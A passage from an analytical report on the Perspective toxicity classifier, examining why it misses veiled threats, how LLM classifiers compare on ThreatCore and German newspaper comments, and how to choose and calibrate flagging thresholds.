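|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threats | 1,670 | 5,876 | 7,546 |
| Implicit threats | 26 | 4,895 | 4,921 |
| Non-threats | 66 | 9,231 | 9,297 |
| Total | 1,762 | 20,002 | 21,764 |

In this dataset, Perspective missed nearly four in five explicit threats. The missed explicit threats outnumber the missed implicit ones, so the tool fails on much more than hints and metaphors. It caught about 14 per cent of explicit and implicit threats combined.

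The precision of 0.283 for implicit threats is misleadingly low because it compares the 26 implicit threats that Perspective flagged with all 66 of its false positives. About 96 per cent of the 1,762 texts it flagged were threats, either explicit or implicit. Recall is the real problem. Perspective flagged 0.5 per cent of implicit threats and 0.7 per cent of non-threats, so at this threshold it was no more likely to catch a veiled threat than to flag a text that threatened nobody. Testing one threshold can't show whether a lower one would separate implicit threats from non-threats.

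The 0.462 in the last row of the published results means that more than half of the texts Perspective let through were threats. That proportion applies only to ThreatCore, where 57 per cent of the texts are threats.

### Could the dataset explain the misses?

Grok-3 and Qwen wrote 84 per cent of the implicit threats, and Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that such texts may differ from real ones in length, vocabulary and style. That can't explain Perspective's low recall, because even if all 26 of the implicit threats it flagged came from the existing datasets, it would have caught only about 3 per cent of the 796 there. Similarly, if Perspective had missed every machine-written explicit threat, its recall on the other 6,130 would still be only 27 per cent.

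The mix of sources might matter more. ThreatGram101 supplied about half of the explicit threats from existing datasets, and its Telegram replies may not look much like the news and Wikipedia comments that Perspective learned from. Bruni and colleagues don't report results by source, so their results don't show whether Perspective does better on threats in news comments. A further test could use Simula's *THREAT*, a corpus of violent threats that ThreatCore's creators couldn't access but that Simula now lists for download.

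The difference in definitions may also excuse some of Perspective's misses. ThreatCore includes punishment and other harm, which Jigsaw's definition of a threat leaves out. A rater following Jigsaw's wording could reasonably decide that "He needs to be tortured" expresses a wish. But for Perspective's recall on explicit threats to reach even 50 per cent, more than half of ThreatCore's explicit threats would have to fall outside Jigsaw's definition. The relabelling of Jigsaw's comments doesn't establish how many do. It shows that most of the comments Jigsaw's raters called threats also meet ThreatCore's definition, but many of ThreatCore's threats could still fall outside Jigsaw's.

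The 78 per cent miss rate for explicit threats applies only to Perspective's threat score, the one attribute of six that the test used. An explicit threat with a low threat score might still get a high toxicity score, and a site that filters on toxicity would then catch it.

An older test shows how much the choice of attribute might matter. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses short sentences written to test for particular weaknesses in hate speech detectors. They include 133 direct threats, such as a promise to shoot the next member of a group that the writer sees, and 140 statements that society should get rid of a group. Perspective caught all 273 in December 2020, using the identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5.

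These sentences were much easier than ThreatCore's. Each named a protected group in plain English, and many differed only in which of seven groups they named. The identity attack score also flagged nearly all of the test's harmless sentences that negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", so it may have been reacting to a group named alongside a violent word. The score would also be little use against personal threats. HateCheck's examples of abuse aimed at individuals include "I will hurt you", and Perspective left about 85 per cent of that set unflagged, which was correct because none of it was hate speech.

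The version of Perspective had probably also changed between the two tests. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the same prompts with a later version and found a net drop of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic. The texts, the attribute, the threshold and probably the model all differ between HateCheck and ThreatCore, and nobody has tested these factors one at a time.

ThreatCore also consists of single texts, without the surrounding conversations. An implicit threat may by definition depend on outside context, but the annotators could only label threats they recognised. A photograph of someone's front door with the words "nice paint job" would frighten the person who lives there but look harmless to an annotator. The hardest threats are therefore missing from the dataset. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private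 Messaging* (2025) reports that a language model given the surrounding conversation detected harassment better than two baseline classifiers. The context probably helped, though some of the gain may have come from the different kind of model.

### How other models did on the same texts

ModernBERT, an open model, failed in the opposite way. Bruni and colleagues used it as a zero-shot classifier, meaning nobody had trained it on this task. The software inserts each class name into the sentence "This text belongs to class …" and the model selects the version that fits best. It correctly classified 90 per cent of implicit threats but only 9 per cent of non-threats. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 13,500 texts as implicit threats, about 9,100 of them wrongly.

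The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.502 for ModernBERT (the unweighted average of F1 over the three classes), but the model's three F1 scores average 0.353, barely above Perspective's 0.333. Macro-F1 hardly distinguishes the two tools, even though one let nearly everything through and the other flagged nearly everything.

The team also tested six language models with five prompts each and reported the results from each model's best prompt. In the next table, a missed threat is one that the model labeled a non-threat. Labeling an implicit threat as explicit doesn't count as a miss, since a moderator would still see it. The paper doesn't report this measure, but it can be calculated from the published precision and recall and the class sizes.

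| Model | Explicit recall | Implicit recall | All threats missed | Non-threats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 22% | 0.5% | 86% | 0.7% |
| ModernBERT | 40% | 90% | 2% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 89% | 2% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70% | 74% | 11% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 84% | 5% | 44% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 77% | 78% | 8% | 34% |
| Grok-3 | 57% | 61% | 24% | 17% |
| Phi-4 14B | 73% | 46% | 7% | 14% |

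Every language model missed far fewer threats than Perspective but flagged far more non-threats. GPT-oss had the highest macro-F1, 0.721, yet flagged a third of the texts that contained no threat. A site with few moderators might find that unworkable, although the false-positive rate would presumably be lower on everyday comments than on texts that earlier annotators had mistaken for threats.

The comparison favours the language models somewhat. The team chose each model's best prompt using the same texts it reports results on, but used one fixed threshold for Perspective. Grok-3 and Qwen also classified texts they had generated, though this doesn't seem to have helped Grok-3, which recognised fewer implicit threats than any other language model except Phi-4. However, the team lacked the hardware for larger open models, and the ones it tested are well behind the best available at the end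 of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Spelling out who harms whom

Bruni and colleagues then tried to improve the results with semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. A language model first extracts the actor who would cause the harm, the harmful action and the victim. In "He needs to be tortured", the action is torture, the victim is "he", and the actor is unstated. The classifying model then receives these three roles and the original text.

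| Model | Macro-F1 without roles | Macro-F1 with roles | Implicit recall without roles | Implicit recall with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.663 | 0.773 | 0.456 | 0.906 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.612 | 0.703 | 0.741 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.565 | 0.668 | 0.891 | 0.687 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.721 | 0.687 | 0.777 | 0.605 |

Three of the four models improved overall, and Phi-4 achieved the best macro-F1 in the study, but it also flagged 21 per cent of non-threats, up from 14. The size of its improvement is doubtful, because its published results without the roles imply that it classified about 23,000 texts, some 1,200 more than ThreatCore contains. Large differences between the five runs averaged in the results could have caused the mismatch. Recall on implicit threats fell for Llama and GPT-oss, so the technique does not reliably find veiled threats.

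The errors that the team examined by hand included many political slogans. Models treated "lock her up!!" and "All the FBI should be put in prison" as threats, and they made the same mistake with a demand to arrest and remove a politician, even with the roles labelled. Such demands probably account for much of the false flagging in the table of models, because texts from ThreatGram101's "judicial" category make up about half of the non-threats. The models also had trouble with distorted spelling. A call to shoot non-binary people, written with long runs of repeated letters, did not register as an explicit threat.

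Bruni and colleagues could not test role labelling with GPT-4o-mini or Grok-3. They used both models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose safety filters blocked the output whenever a model had to spell out the violent act.

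## Why do veiled threats get low scores?

Veiled threats probably score low mainly because few of the comments used to train Perspective were veiled threats, and raters probably marked many of those few as harmless. An experiment on a copy of Perspective supports this explanation, although it used offensive jokes and stereotypes instead of threats. Missing context must also play a part, because some threats look innocent to anyone who doesn't know the sender and the target. The design of the model seems to matter less.

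Jigsaw has published neither its models nor its full training data, so outsiders have to infer the causes from the rating instructions, the datasets Jigsaw has released, and tests on other models.

### The question that raters answered

Perspective's score predicts how people would rate a comment, so a veiled threat should score high only if raters would recognise the threat. Jigsaw hired its raters through Crowdflower, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Rieder and Skop report that, for the main toxicity model, at least ten raters placed each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". They also answered five yes-or-no questions, including whether the comment was threatening.

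A remark such as "Nice house. Shame if something happened to it" arguably falls outside the published definition of toxicity because it isn't rude. But the rating instructions also covered comments that were "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so a rater who recognised the remark as a threat could mark it as toxic even though it was polite. The wording of the instructions therefore weakens the explanation that veiled threats get low scores because the definition requires rudeness.

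*#ContextMatters* (2021), a study of tools that detect abuse of women in politics, links such misses to Perspective's definition of toxicity and its crowd-sourced labels. It notes that microaggressions, which are subtle and often unconscious slights, can use positive language. Its examples include messages aimed at Jacinda Ardern and Kamala Harris, but examples can't show whether different instructions for raters would have raised the scores. The definition also does little to explain a low threat score, because raters answered the question about threats separately. ThreatCore used the threat score, so its results must have mostly other causes.

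A likelier cause is that Jigsaw uses the share of raters who ticked an attribute as the label. If three of ten raters recognise the remark about the house as a threat, its label is 0.3. A model that predicted the label perfectly would return 0.3, and a site with a threshold of 0.7 would let the threat through, even though the model had made no error by the standard of its training.

Raters can agree that a comment is abusive but disagree about whether it is a threat, which can lower its threat label. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85 per cent of the comments. Even those who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Jigsaw's raters could label a comment as both, which would reduce this effect.

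Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, also suspect that the labels favour the majority's reading. They wrote 250 test sentences, most of them meant to be harmful without sounding toxic. One offers to keep the listener's secret as long as the listener obeys. Perspective scored this blackmail 0.116 for toxicity, lower than the 0.167 it gave a remark about somebody's very long hair.

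Perspective caught only 5 per cent of all the sentences in the set that the three researchers themselves considered toxic. This figure can't be generalised, because they kept most of the sentences only after checking that Perspective scored them below 0.5. The blackmail sentence was one of those they wrote without checking first. The test also doesn't establish that majority opinion causes the low scores. That would require a random group of people to rate the sentences, which Piedras and colleagues leave to future work.

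*ModelCitizens* (2025) avoids part of the problem by having 828 raters in the United States judge whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, rather than whether it might make an unspecified user leave a discussion. But a veiled threat often targets one person, and even raters from that person's group may miss a hint that only the target would understand.

### Few examples, and some with the wrong label

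Among the public comments that Jigsaw's raters had labeled as threats, Bruni and colleagues found only 56 veiled ones. Nobody has counted the veiled threats that the raters overlooked. These do more damage than threats absent from the data, because their labels are near zero and a model trained on them learns that such wording is harmless.

The public data also come from places where veiled threats are probably uncommon. Besides the Civil Comments collection, Jigsaw released about 160,000 labelled comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Someone who wants to frighten a former partner is more likely to send a private message than to post on either site. The private training data may differ. Lees and colleagues describe 38 million labelled records, mostly in English, drawn from comments that customers sent to Perspective, but the share of veiled threats among them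 is unknown.

Adding more examples of veiled toxicity to the training data is difficult. Han and Tsvetkov (2020) point out in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* that a search for offensive words won't find remarks that don't contain them, and that a random sample of posts will include very few such remarks. Untrained raters may also mislabel the ones that turn up.

The mathematics of training explains why rare examples have so little effect. The model that Lees and colleagues describe learns by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which for one comment and one attribute is

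loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is the raters' label and p is the model's score. If the model can't distinguish between the comments in a group, the total penalty is lowest when it gives each one the average of their labels.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 comments that praise something and add that it would be a shame to lose it. In 990 of them the writer is sincere and the label is 0. The other ten are threats labeled 0.8. The average label is (990 × 0 + 10 × 0.8) ÷ 1,000, or 0.008, so the threats will score close to zero unless the model learns some feature that distinguishes them, and ten examples give it little to learn from. If raters missed five of the threats and labeled them 0, the average would fall to 0.004, and the labels on the ten threats would contradict each other.

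The same process raises scores for words that appear mostly in abuse, which is plausibly also why the names of some groups raise scores. Piedras and colleagues wrote an admiring sentence about a surfer that included the word "freaking", and it scored 0.672, almost six times as high as the blackmail.

### An experiment on a copy of Perspective

Han and Tsvetkov tested how far wrong labels could cause such misses. They couldn't retrain Perspective, so they trained BERT, an openly available language model, to reproduce Perspective's decisions on posts from SBIC, one of the datasets used in the 2025 audit. Perspective still used an older kind of neural network in 2020.

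To build a set of veiled offences, the researchers took posts that annotators considered offensive to some group and kept the 3,000 or so with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores. These averaged about 0.17, the same as 10,000 random Reddit posts. They also chose harmless posts with the same average score, and overtly offensive ones that scored above 0.8. They trained their copy of Perspective on 2,000 veiled, 2,000 overt and 8,000 harmless posts, labelling the veiled posts "harmless" to match Perspective's decisions.

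On new posts, the copy caught 97.2 per cent of the overt offences and 1.2 per cent of the veiled ones, and it correctly passed 99.6 per cent of the harmless posts. Han and Tsvetkov had picked the veiled posts for their low scores, and Perspective itself would have caught none of them at a threshold of 0.5, so the 1.2 per cent does not estimate how much veiled abuse Perspective catches in general. It does confirm that the copy missed the same kind of abuse as Perspective, which made it usable for the experiment.

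They then looked for the training posts that had taught the copy its mistake. As probes, they used 100 labelled veiled offences that the copy should have caught. During training, each post pushes the model's internal settings in some direction, which can be calculated from the gradient of the loss. The most successful of the four search methods compared the push from a training post with the push that would make the model more confident in its wrong answer on a probe:

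influence = sum over training rounds of ∇L(training post, its label) · ∇L(probe, wrong label)

L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The dot denotes the dot product, which is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way, so a training post with a high total helped produce the mistake.

Han and Tsvetkov took the posts labelled harmless and ranked them by their average influence across the probes. The top 2,000 included 961 veiled offences, compared with about 400 in a random selection of that size. A simpler method, which looked for training posts with similar internal representations, found 570. The influence method could also find a different form of prejudice from the one in the probe. For example, a probe describing wives as valuable only for their chastity led to a homophobic remark phrased as affection.

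Finally, they changed the labels and retrained the copy. The table gives the share of each kind of post that it then classified correctly.

| Labels used for training | Veiled offences | Harmless posts | Overt offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective's decisions | 1.2% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Only the real offences in the top 2,000 relabelled | 37.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| All of the top 2,000 relabelled as offensive | 51.1% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
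| Correct labels throughout | 76.0% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Relabelling all 2,000 posts requires no further human judgement, but it mislabels more than 1,000 harmless ones. The original copy wrongly flagged four of every 1,000 harmless posts, while the copy retrained on these labels wrongly flagged 124. When only the real offences were relabelled, the retrained copy wrongly flagged 24 but caught fewer veiled posts.

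The bottom row is the best available evidence that labels matter. Changing only the labels on the same posts raised the share of veiled offences that the model caught from 1.2 to 76 per cent. The model had no information about the sender or the conversation, so the words alone were enough to identify most of these posts.

When more than one annotator rated a veiled post, they all found it offensive in about 87 per cent of cases. The figure is high partly because Han and Tsvetkov selected posts that most annotators found offensive, but it does show that people can recognise this kind of veiled offence.

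The result may not carry over fully to threats. SBIC consists largely of jokes and stereotypes about well-known groups, whereas a threat against a private person may contain fewer cues that a model can use. Veiled offences also made up a sixth of the training posts, far more than in ordinary traffic. So the experiment shows that wrong labels are enough to produce this kind of failure in a copy, but not how much of Perspective's own failure they cause.

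### What a reader adds to the text

"Nice house. Shame if something happened to it" contains no violent verb and names neither an attacker nor a victim, but a human reader supplies all three. Many people know the line as a stock phrase of film gangsters collecting protection money. If it comes from a stranger, the recipient realises that the stranger knows where they live. If the stranger's previous message demanded money, the recipient can work out that the stranger is threatening to damage their home unless they pay.

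A neighbour could write the same words as the gangster under an article about an eroding cliff and mean them kindly. Perspective would give both comments the same score because their text is identical. If that score is above the threshold, the tool flags the neighbour's harmless comment, and if it is below, the tool misses the gangster's threat. Better labels can't solve this, because no model can distinguish between two identical inputs.

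It is uncertain how many veiled threats depend on context to this extent. Missing context can't fully explain why Perspective caught almost none of ThreatCore's implicit threats, because five of the six language models recognised most of them from the text alone. But real threats may depend on context more often than ThreatCore's do.

Rieder and Skop note that the raters who labeled the training data also judged comments without the surrounding conversation. They would have given a low label to a threat that made sense only as a reply, and showing the model the conversation later would not correct that.

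Jigsaw and the Athens University of Economics and Business studied whether context would help by collecting labels from people who could see the previous comment. Context made some comments seem more toxic and others less so, and it reversed a significant share of the judgements. Yet Jigsaw reports that adding context did not appear to improve the classifiers, which surprised the researchers.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021) argue in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* that posts whose toxicity depends on the conversation are rare in existing datasets, so a model trained on those datasets gains almost nothing from using the conversation and learns to ignore it. They built a dataset of about 10,000 posts to help researchers identify when context matters. Conversations do contain useful signals for some tasks. Jigsaw, for example, describes a simple model that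 came close to human performance at predicting when a discussion was about to turn hostile.

The previous comment may not be enough to identify a threat. The recipient of the remark about the house may be thinking of a court case, an old relationship or a car that was parked outside last night. Hartmann and colleagues argue that any successor to Perspective should accept information about the sender, the target and the earlier conversation. They acknowledge that the operator would then hold more personal data about people who are already vulnerable.

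### Is the model itself the problem?

In 2022, Lees and colleagues described a new Perspective model that Jigsaw had launched in December 2021 for ten additional languages. Many earlier models split text into words or word fragments from a fixed list, so an unusual spelling or an emoji could cause trouble. The new model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one byte.

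At each position in the text, the model calculates how much weight to give each block of one to four bytes. It learns these weights during training, so nobody has to supply a list of words. The model then merges neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence and passes the result to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer's layers combine information from different parts of the text, so "happened" can affect how the model represents "shame". A final layer turns the result into scores between 0 and 1.

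Jigsaw and Google trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to fill in deleted stretches of text. Half the text came from web pages and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. In the second stage, it learned to predict the raters' labels on the 38 million records. The first stage could have taught the model how people use the gangster's line, but only the second taught it how toxic to score such language. If raters gave veiled threats low labels, a better model design will reproduce those low labels more accurately.

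Working with bytes helps when people disguise the spelling of an offensive word. It also seems to help with emoji. After extra training, the larger version of the model correctly classified 90.8 per cent of a set of emoji-based messages, compared with 87.9 per cent for the best earlier model. The byte-level design offers no obvious advantage with veiled threats, because they normally use ordinary, correctly spelled words.

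Processing text as bytes doesn't seem to be a handicap. In the test on covertly toxic comments, mT5, which processes word fragments, reached the same AUC as the new byte-level model, 0.607. A smaller version of the byte-level model, with 102 million parameters instead of 268 million, reached 0.604. If neither the way of splitting text nor a moderate increase in size makes a difference, the limit probably lies in something the models had in common, such as inconsistent labels, too few examples or missing context, though the test can't show which.

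A far larger model might still do better. Piedras and colleagues gave their sentences to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, with a few worked examples. It caught 52 per cent of the toxic sentences, about ten times Perspective's share, which they attribute largely to its size and the range of text it was trained on. But they had written the sentences to fool Perspective, not GPT-3. On 1,000 tweets from an independent test of hate speech detection, the gap was much smaller, with F1 scores of 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.48 for Perspective. Jigsaw also had less freedom to choose a huge model because its customers needed scores almost immediately, and it had rejected some earlier candidates for being too slow.

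It isn't clear when, or whether, Jigsaw switched English to the new model. The 2021 launch left the existing languages unchanged, although Jigsaw planned to switch them later. Piedras and colleagues assumed they were testing the new model, while Han and Tsvetkov had certainly copied an older one. If English was switched, veiled abuse could get low scores under two different designs, which would be another reason to look for the cause in the data.

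## What is gained and lost by moving the threshold?

Perspective's customers can move the threshold, but they can't change the model or the labels behind it. Jigsaw favours high thresholds, which keep wrong flags rare. In a test on German newspaper comments, a threshold of 0.8 wrongly flagged only one comment but missed 323 of the 329 hateful ones. A threshold of 0.38 caught almost half of the hateful comments but also flagged 187 harmless ones. Which result is better depends on how much each kind of error harms the site and its readers.

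### Jigsaw's advice

Jigsaw's documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, suggests different thresholds for different jobs.

| User | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| Social scientists studying harassment | Try 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Machine learning researchers removing toxic text from their data | Use 0.9 or 0.95 |
| A platform with few moderators | Publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review |
| A publisher with many moderators | Review everything, with extra time for scores from 0.3 to 0.7 |

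The documentation cites bias as the reason to use a high threshold for data filtering, since a low one flags more harmless comments that merely name a group. According to Jigsaw, most customers, including the New York Times, chose a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. The company told VentureBeat in late 2021 that it was intent on reducing false positives in that range.

Jigsaw's advice against fully automated moderation weakens the case for a high threshold. If software deletes flagged comments automatically, a wrong flag removes a comment that should have stayed up, but if a moderator reads them first, it causes only a short delay and takes a little of the moderator's time. A site with human review can therefore flag more comments.

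In their 2025 audit of five services, Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective came with real guidance on thresholds. The other providers left the choice to the customer.

### The German newspaper test

Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, tried three thresholds on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. Twelve people, including professional moderators, had labelled 329 of the comments as hate speech. Their broad definition covered insults, threats and obscene language as well as racism and sexism, so it was closer to Jigsaw's idea of toxicity than most definitions of hate speech are. The test flagged a comment if its score on any of Perspective's six attributes was above the threshold.

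| Threshold | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 154 | 187 | 175 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 65 | 238 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 81.0% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 323 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 79.7% |

The paper gives counts only for the 0.8 threshold, but the counts at the other thresholds follow from the precision and recall it reports. It lists the precision at 0.5 as 0.59, which looks like an error, since the published recall and F1 fit a precision of 0.58.

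At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective flagged seven comments out of 1,592. Six of those flags were correct, a precision of 0.86, and one more wrong flag would have cut it to 0.75. Flagging nothing would have been almost as accurate, at 79.3 per cent.

A technical fault may account for some of the misses. When the researchers didn't specify a language, Perspective returned error messages for some comments in dialect, and the test counted those comments as harmless. One such comment called somebody a "little brown bastard". Setting the language to German stopped the errors, but Weber and colleagues don't report how many of the 323 misses the errors caused.

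The 2 per cent recall also can't be assumed to hold for English, because the same score can mean different things in different languages. In their 2026 review of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the insult only in English.

### GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint on the same comments

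Weber and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint and GPT-4o, a general language model, on the same comments, using the versions available in June 2024. They gave GPT-4o the newspapers' definition of hate speech and required a yes or no answer. They also had results from an open model that an earlier team had trained on comments from the same collection. The counts for GPT-4o and the endpoint are averages over three runs.

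| Tool | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 225 | 207 | 104 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 253 | 290 | 76 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 228 | 219 | 101 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 231 | 383 | 98 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Model trained on similar comments | 280 | 577 | 49 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

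OpenAI's endpoint caught about as many hateful comments as GPT-4o with four examples, but it wrongly flagged 164 more comments. Both caught far more than Perspective at any of the three thresholds tested. Nobody tested Perspective below 0.38, so it might have matched their recall at a lower threshold, though probably with many wrong flags.

GPT-4o returned no score, so it had no threshold to move. But adding one example of hate speech to its prompt had much the same effect as lowering a threshold, producing 28 more correct flags and 83 more wrong ones.

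The researchers then decided that some of the labels were wrong. They had three annotators rejudge the 314 comments on which GPT-4o disagreed with the original label, independently and without seeing the old labels. The annotators sided with GPT-4o on 201 of them (about 64 per cent), which changed 137 labels from harmless to hateful and the rest from hateful to harmless. GPT-4o with one example reached a recall of 0.95 on the new labels.

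That figure overstates GPT-4o's performance. Each changed label turned one of its errors into a correct answer, but nobody rechecked the comments where it had agreed with a possibly wrong label. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and the original labels give a fairer comparison. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective did no better on the new labels, catching 6 of 401 hateful comments.

### How much does each error cost?

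A customer can work out the best threshold from the cost of a wrong flag, W, and the cost of a miss, M. Suppose a comment has a probability p of being abusive. If the site flags it, the site risks a wrong flag, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If the site leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the site should flag anything more likely than not to be abusive. If a miss does three times as much harm as a wrong flag, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25.

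The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how much worse a site considers a wrong flag than a miss. If Perspective's scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.7 would make sense for a site that considers a wrong flag 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and 0.9 for one that considers it nine times as bad. A newspaper that deletes comments automatically might accept those ratios for petty insults, but they are hard to defend for threats.

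A similar calculation using the German counts does not require calibrated scores. If a miss is m times as bad as a wrong flag, the total harm, measured in wrong flags, is 187 + 175m at a threshold of 0.38, 65 + 238m at 0.5, and 1 + 323m at 0.8.

| Threshold | Total if a miss costs 0.5 | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 274.5 | 362 | **887** |
| 0.5 | 184 | **303** | 1,017 |
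| 0.8 | **162.5** | 324 | 1,293 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 64 wrong flags and prevents 85 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 0.75 times as bad as a wrong flag (64 ÷ 85). Lowering it further to 0.38 adds 122 wrong flags and prevents only 63 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1.94 times as bad. Of the three thresholds, 0.8, the one in Jigsaw's recommended range, is best only for a newspaper that considers publishing a hateful comment less bad than holding back a harmless one.

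The moderators who helped to label the comments had the opposite preference. They told the researchers that they wanted as little undetected hate speech as possible and could tolerate wrong flags, because staff check every comment by hand anyway. Weber and colleagues therefore reported F2, a relative of F1 that gives a miss four times the weight of a wrong flag:

F2 = 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + wrong flags + 4 × misses)

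Perspective's F2 was 0.46 at a threshold of 0.38, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.8. GPT-4o with one example reached 0.68.

When GPT-4o is added to the cost comparison, Perspective at 0.38, the lowest threshold, is never the cheapest option, at least if the newspaper ignores the price of running each tool. GPT-4o without examples in its prompt costs 207 + 104m, which is less than Perspective at 0.5 once a miss costs slightly more than a wrong flag.

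With the revised labels, the switching points fall to about 0.22 and 0.57, so even a newspaper that considers the two errors equally bad should choose a threshold of 0.38. But Perspective's output also changed between the tests. It flagged 341 comments at 0.38 in the first and 291 in the second, although the researchers had removed only one comment in between.

### Turning a score into a probability

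The cost rule works only if scores are real probabilities, and Jigsaw has said they are. Lucy Vasserman, an engineer there, told VentureBeat that "Perspective scores already represent probabilities". Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had earlier found otherwise in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election and drew 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores, 1,000 in all. Five trained annotators judged each tweet by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. For a tweet with a score of about 0.7, the probability that most annotators would call it toxic was only about 0.2.

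This reverses which error the threshold implies is worse. Flagging at a real probability of 0.2 makes sense if a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, whereas 0.7 on calibrated scores implied that a wrong flag was more than twice as bad as a miss. In the German test, by contrast, 57 per cent of comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 were hateful. The two tests used different languages, definitions and versions of Perspective, and the German comments contained a lot of hate speech. Customers can't tell from Jigsaw's recommended range alone what balance of misses and wrong flags it implies on their own site.

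A site can choose its threshold by calibrating the scores on its own comments. Like Vidgen and colleagues, it can sample comments evenly across the range of scores, have people label them, and fit a rising curve that converts each score into a probability that the comment is toxic. It then sets the threshold at the score where that probability reaches W ÷ (W + M), where W is the harm of a wrong flag and M is the harm of a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, that probability is 0.2, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7 for the election tweets.

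The researchers fitted the curve to 80 per cent of the tweets and tested it on the rest. Calibration cut the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic), from 0.25 to 0.06. It doesn't change which tweets score higher than others, so the AUC stayed at 0.899.

The curve was least certain between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most. Many customers set their thresholds in or near that range, where a small change can alter a finding. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two that scored above 0.8, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would multiply the number of tweets counted as abusive by five.

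A site would also have to repeat the exercise when the provider changes the model. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw adjusted its scores mainly to keep 0.8 a useful threshold across versions. But when researchers rescored the same set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49 per cent. Jigsaw published no version numbers that would have warned customers of such a shift.

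### Misses that a lower threshold can't fix

Lowering the threshold catches more abuse without flagging many harmless texts only if the abusive texts score above most of the harmless ones. They often did on ToxiGen, where Perspective's AUC was 82.9 per cent but its accuracy was only 61.6 per cent. Hartmann and colleagues noticed such gaps for several services and suspected that the threshold partly caused them.

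The 21-point gap overstates how much of the error comes from the threshold, since accuracy is usually lower than AUC even at the best threshold. As a rough estimate, if the hateful and harmless scores followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.829 would allow an accuracy of about 75 per cent on a balanced set. Perspective would then catch about 75 per cent of the hateful sentences instead of 25, but it would also flag about 25 per cent of the harmless ones instead of 1. Moving the threshold could therefore catch much of the missed hate, but few sites could handle that many false alarms without human reviewers.

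On HateXplain, the AUC was only 70.2 per cent, which means that if you pair a toxic post with a non-toxic one, the non-toxic post gets the higher score roughly three times in ten. Moving the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the scores.

The German comments seem closer to HateXplain than to ToxiGen. Of the 329 hateful comments, 175 scored 0.38 or lower on all six attributes, as did 1,076 harmless ones. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at the three thresholds and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.67. The true AUC is probably somewhat higher because three points leave most of the curve unmeasured.

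Political incivility may be even harder to detect. In Gervais and colleagues' test on congressional tweets, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, F1 never rose above 0.33. With an F1 of 0.33, a threshold that caught half of the uncivil tweets would produce flags that were wrong three quarters of the time, while one that achieved a precision of 0.9 would catch about a fifth of the uncivil tweets.

No threshold can repair that result, but poor ranking may not be the only cause. F1 also falls when the target content is rare. If more than a fifth of the tweets had been uncivil, flagging every tweet would have given an F1 above 0.33, so the share must have been smaller. The invented site at the start had an AUC of about 0.90 and an F1 of 0.60 at a threshold of 0.5. If 1 per cent of its comments were abusive instead of 5, the same scores and threshold would give an F1 of 0.33.

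### Separate thresholds for separate attributes

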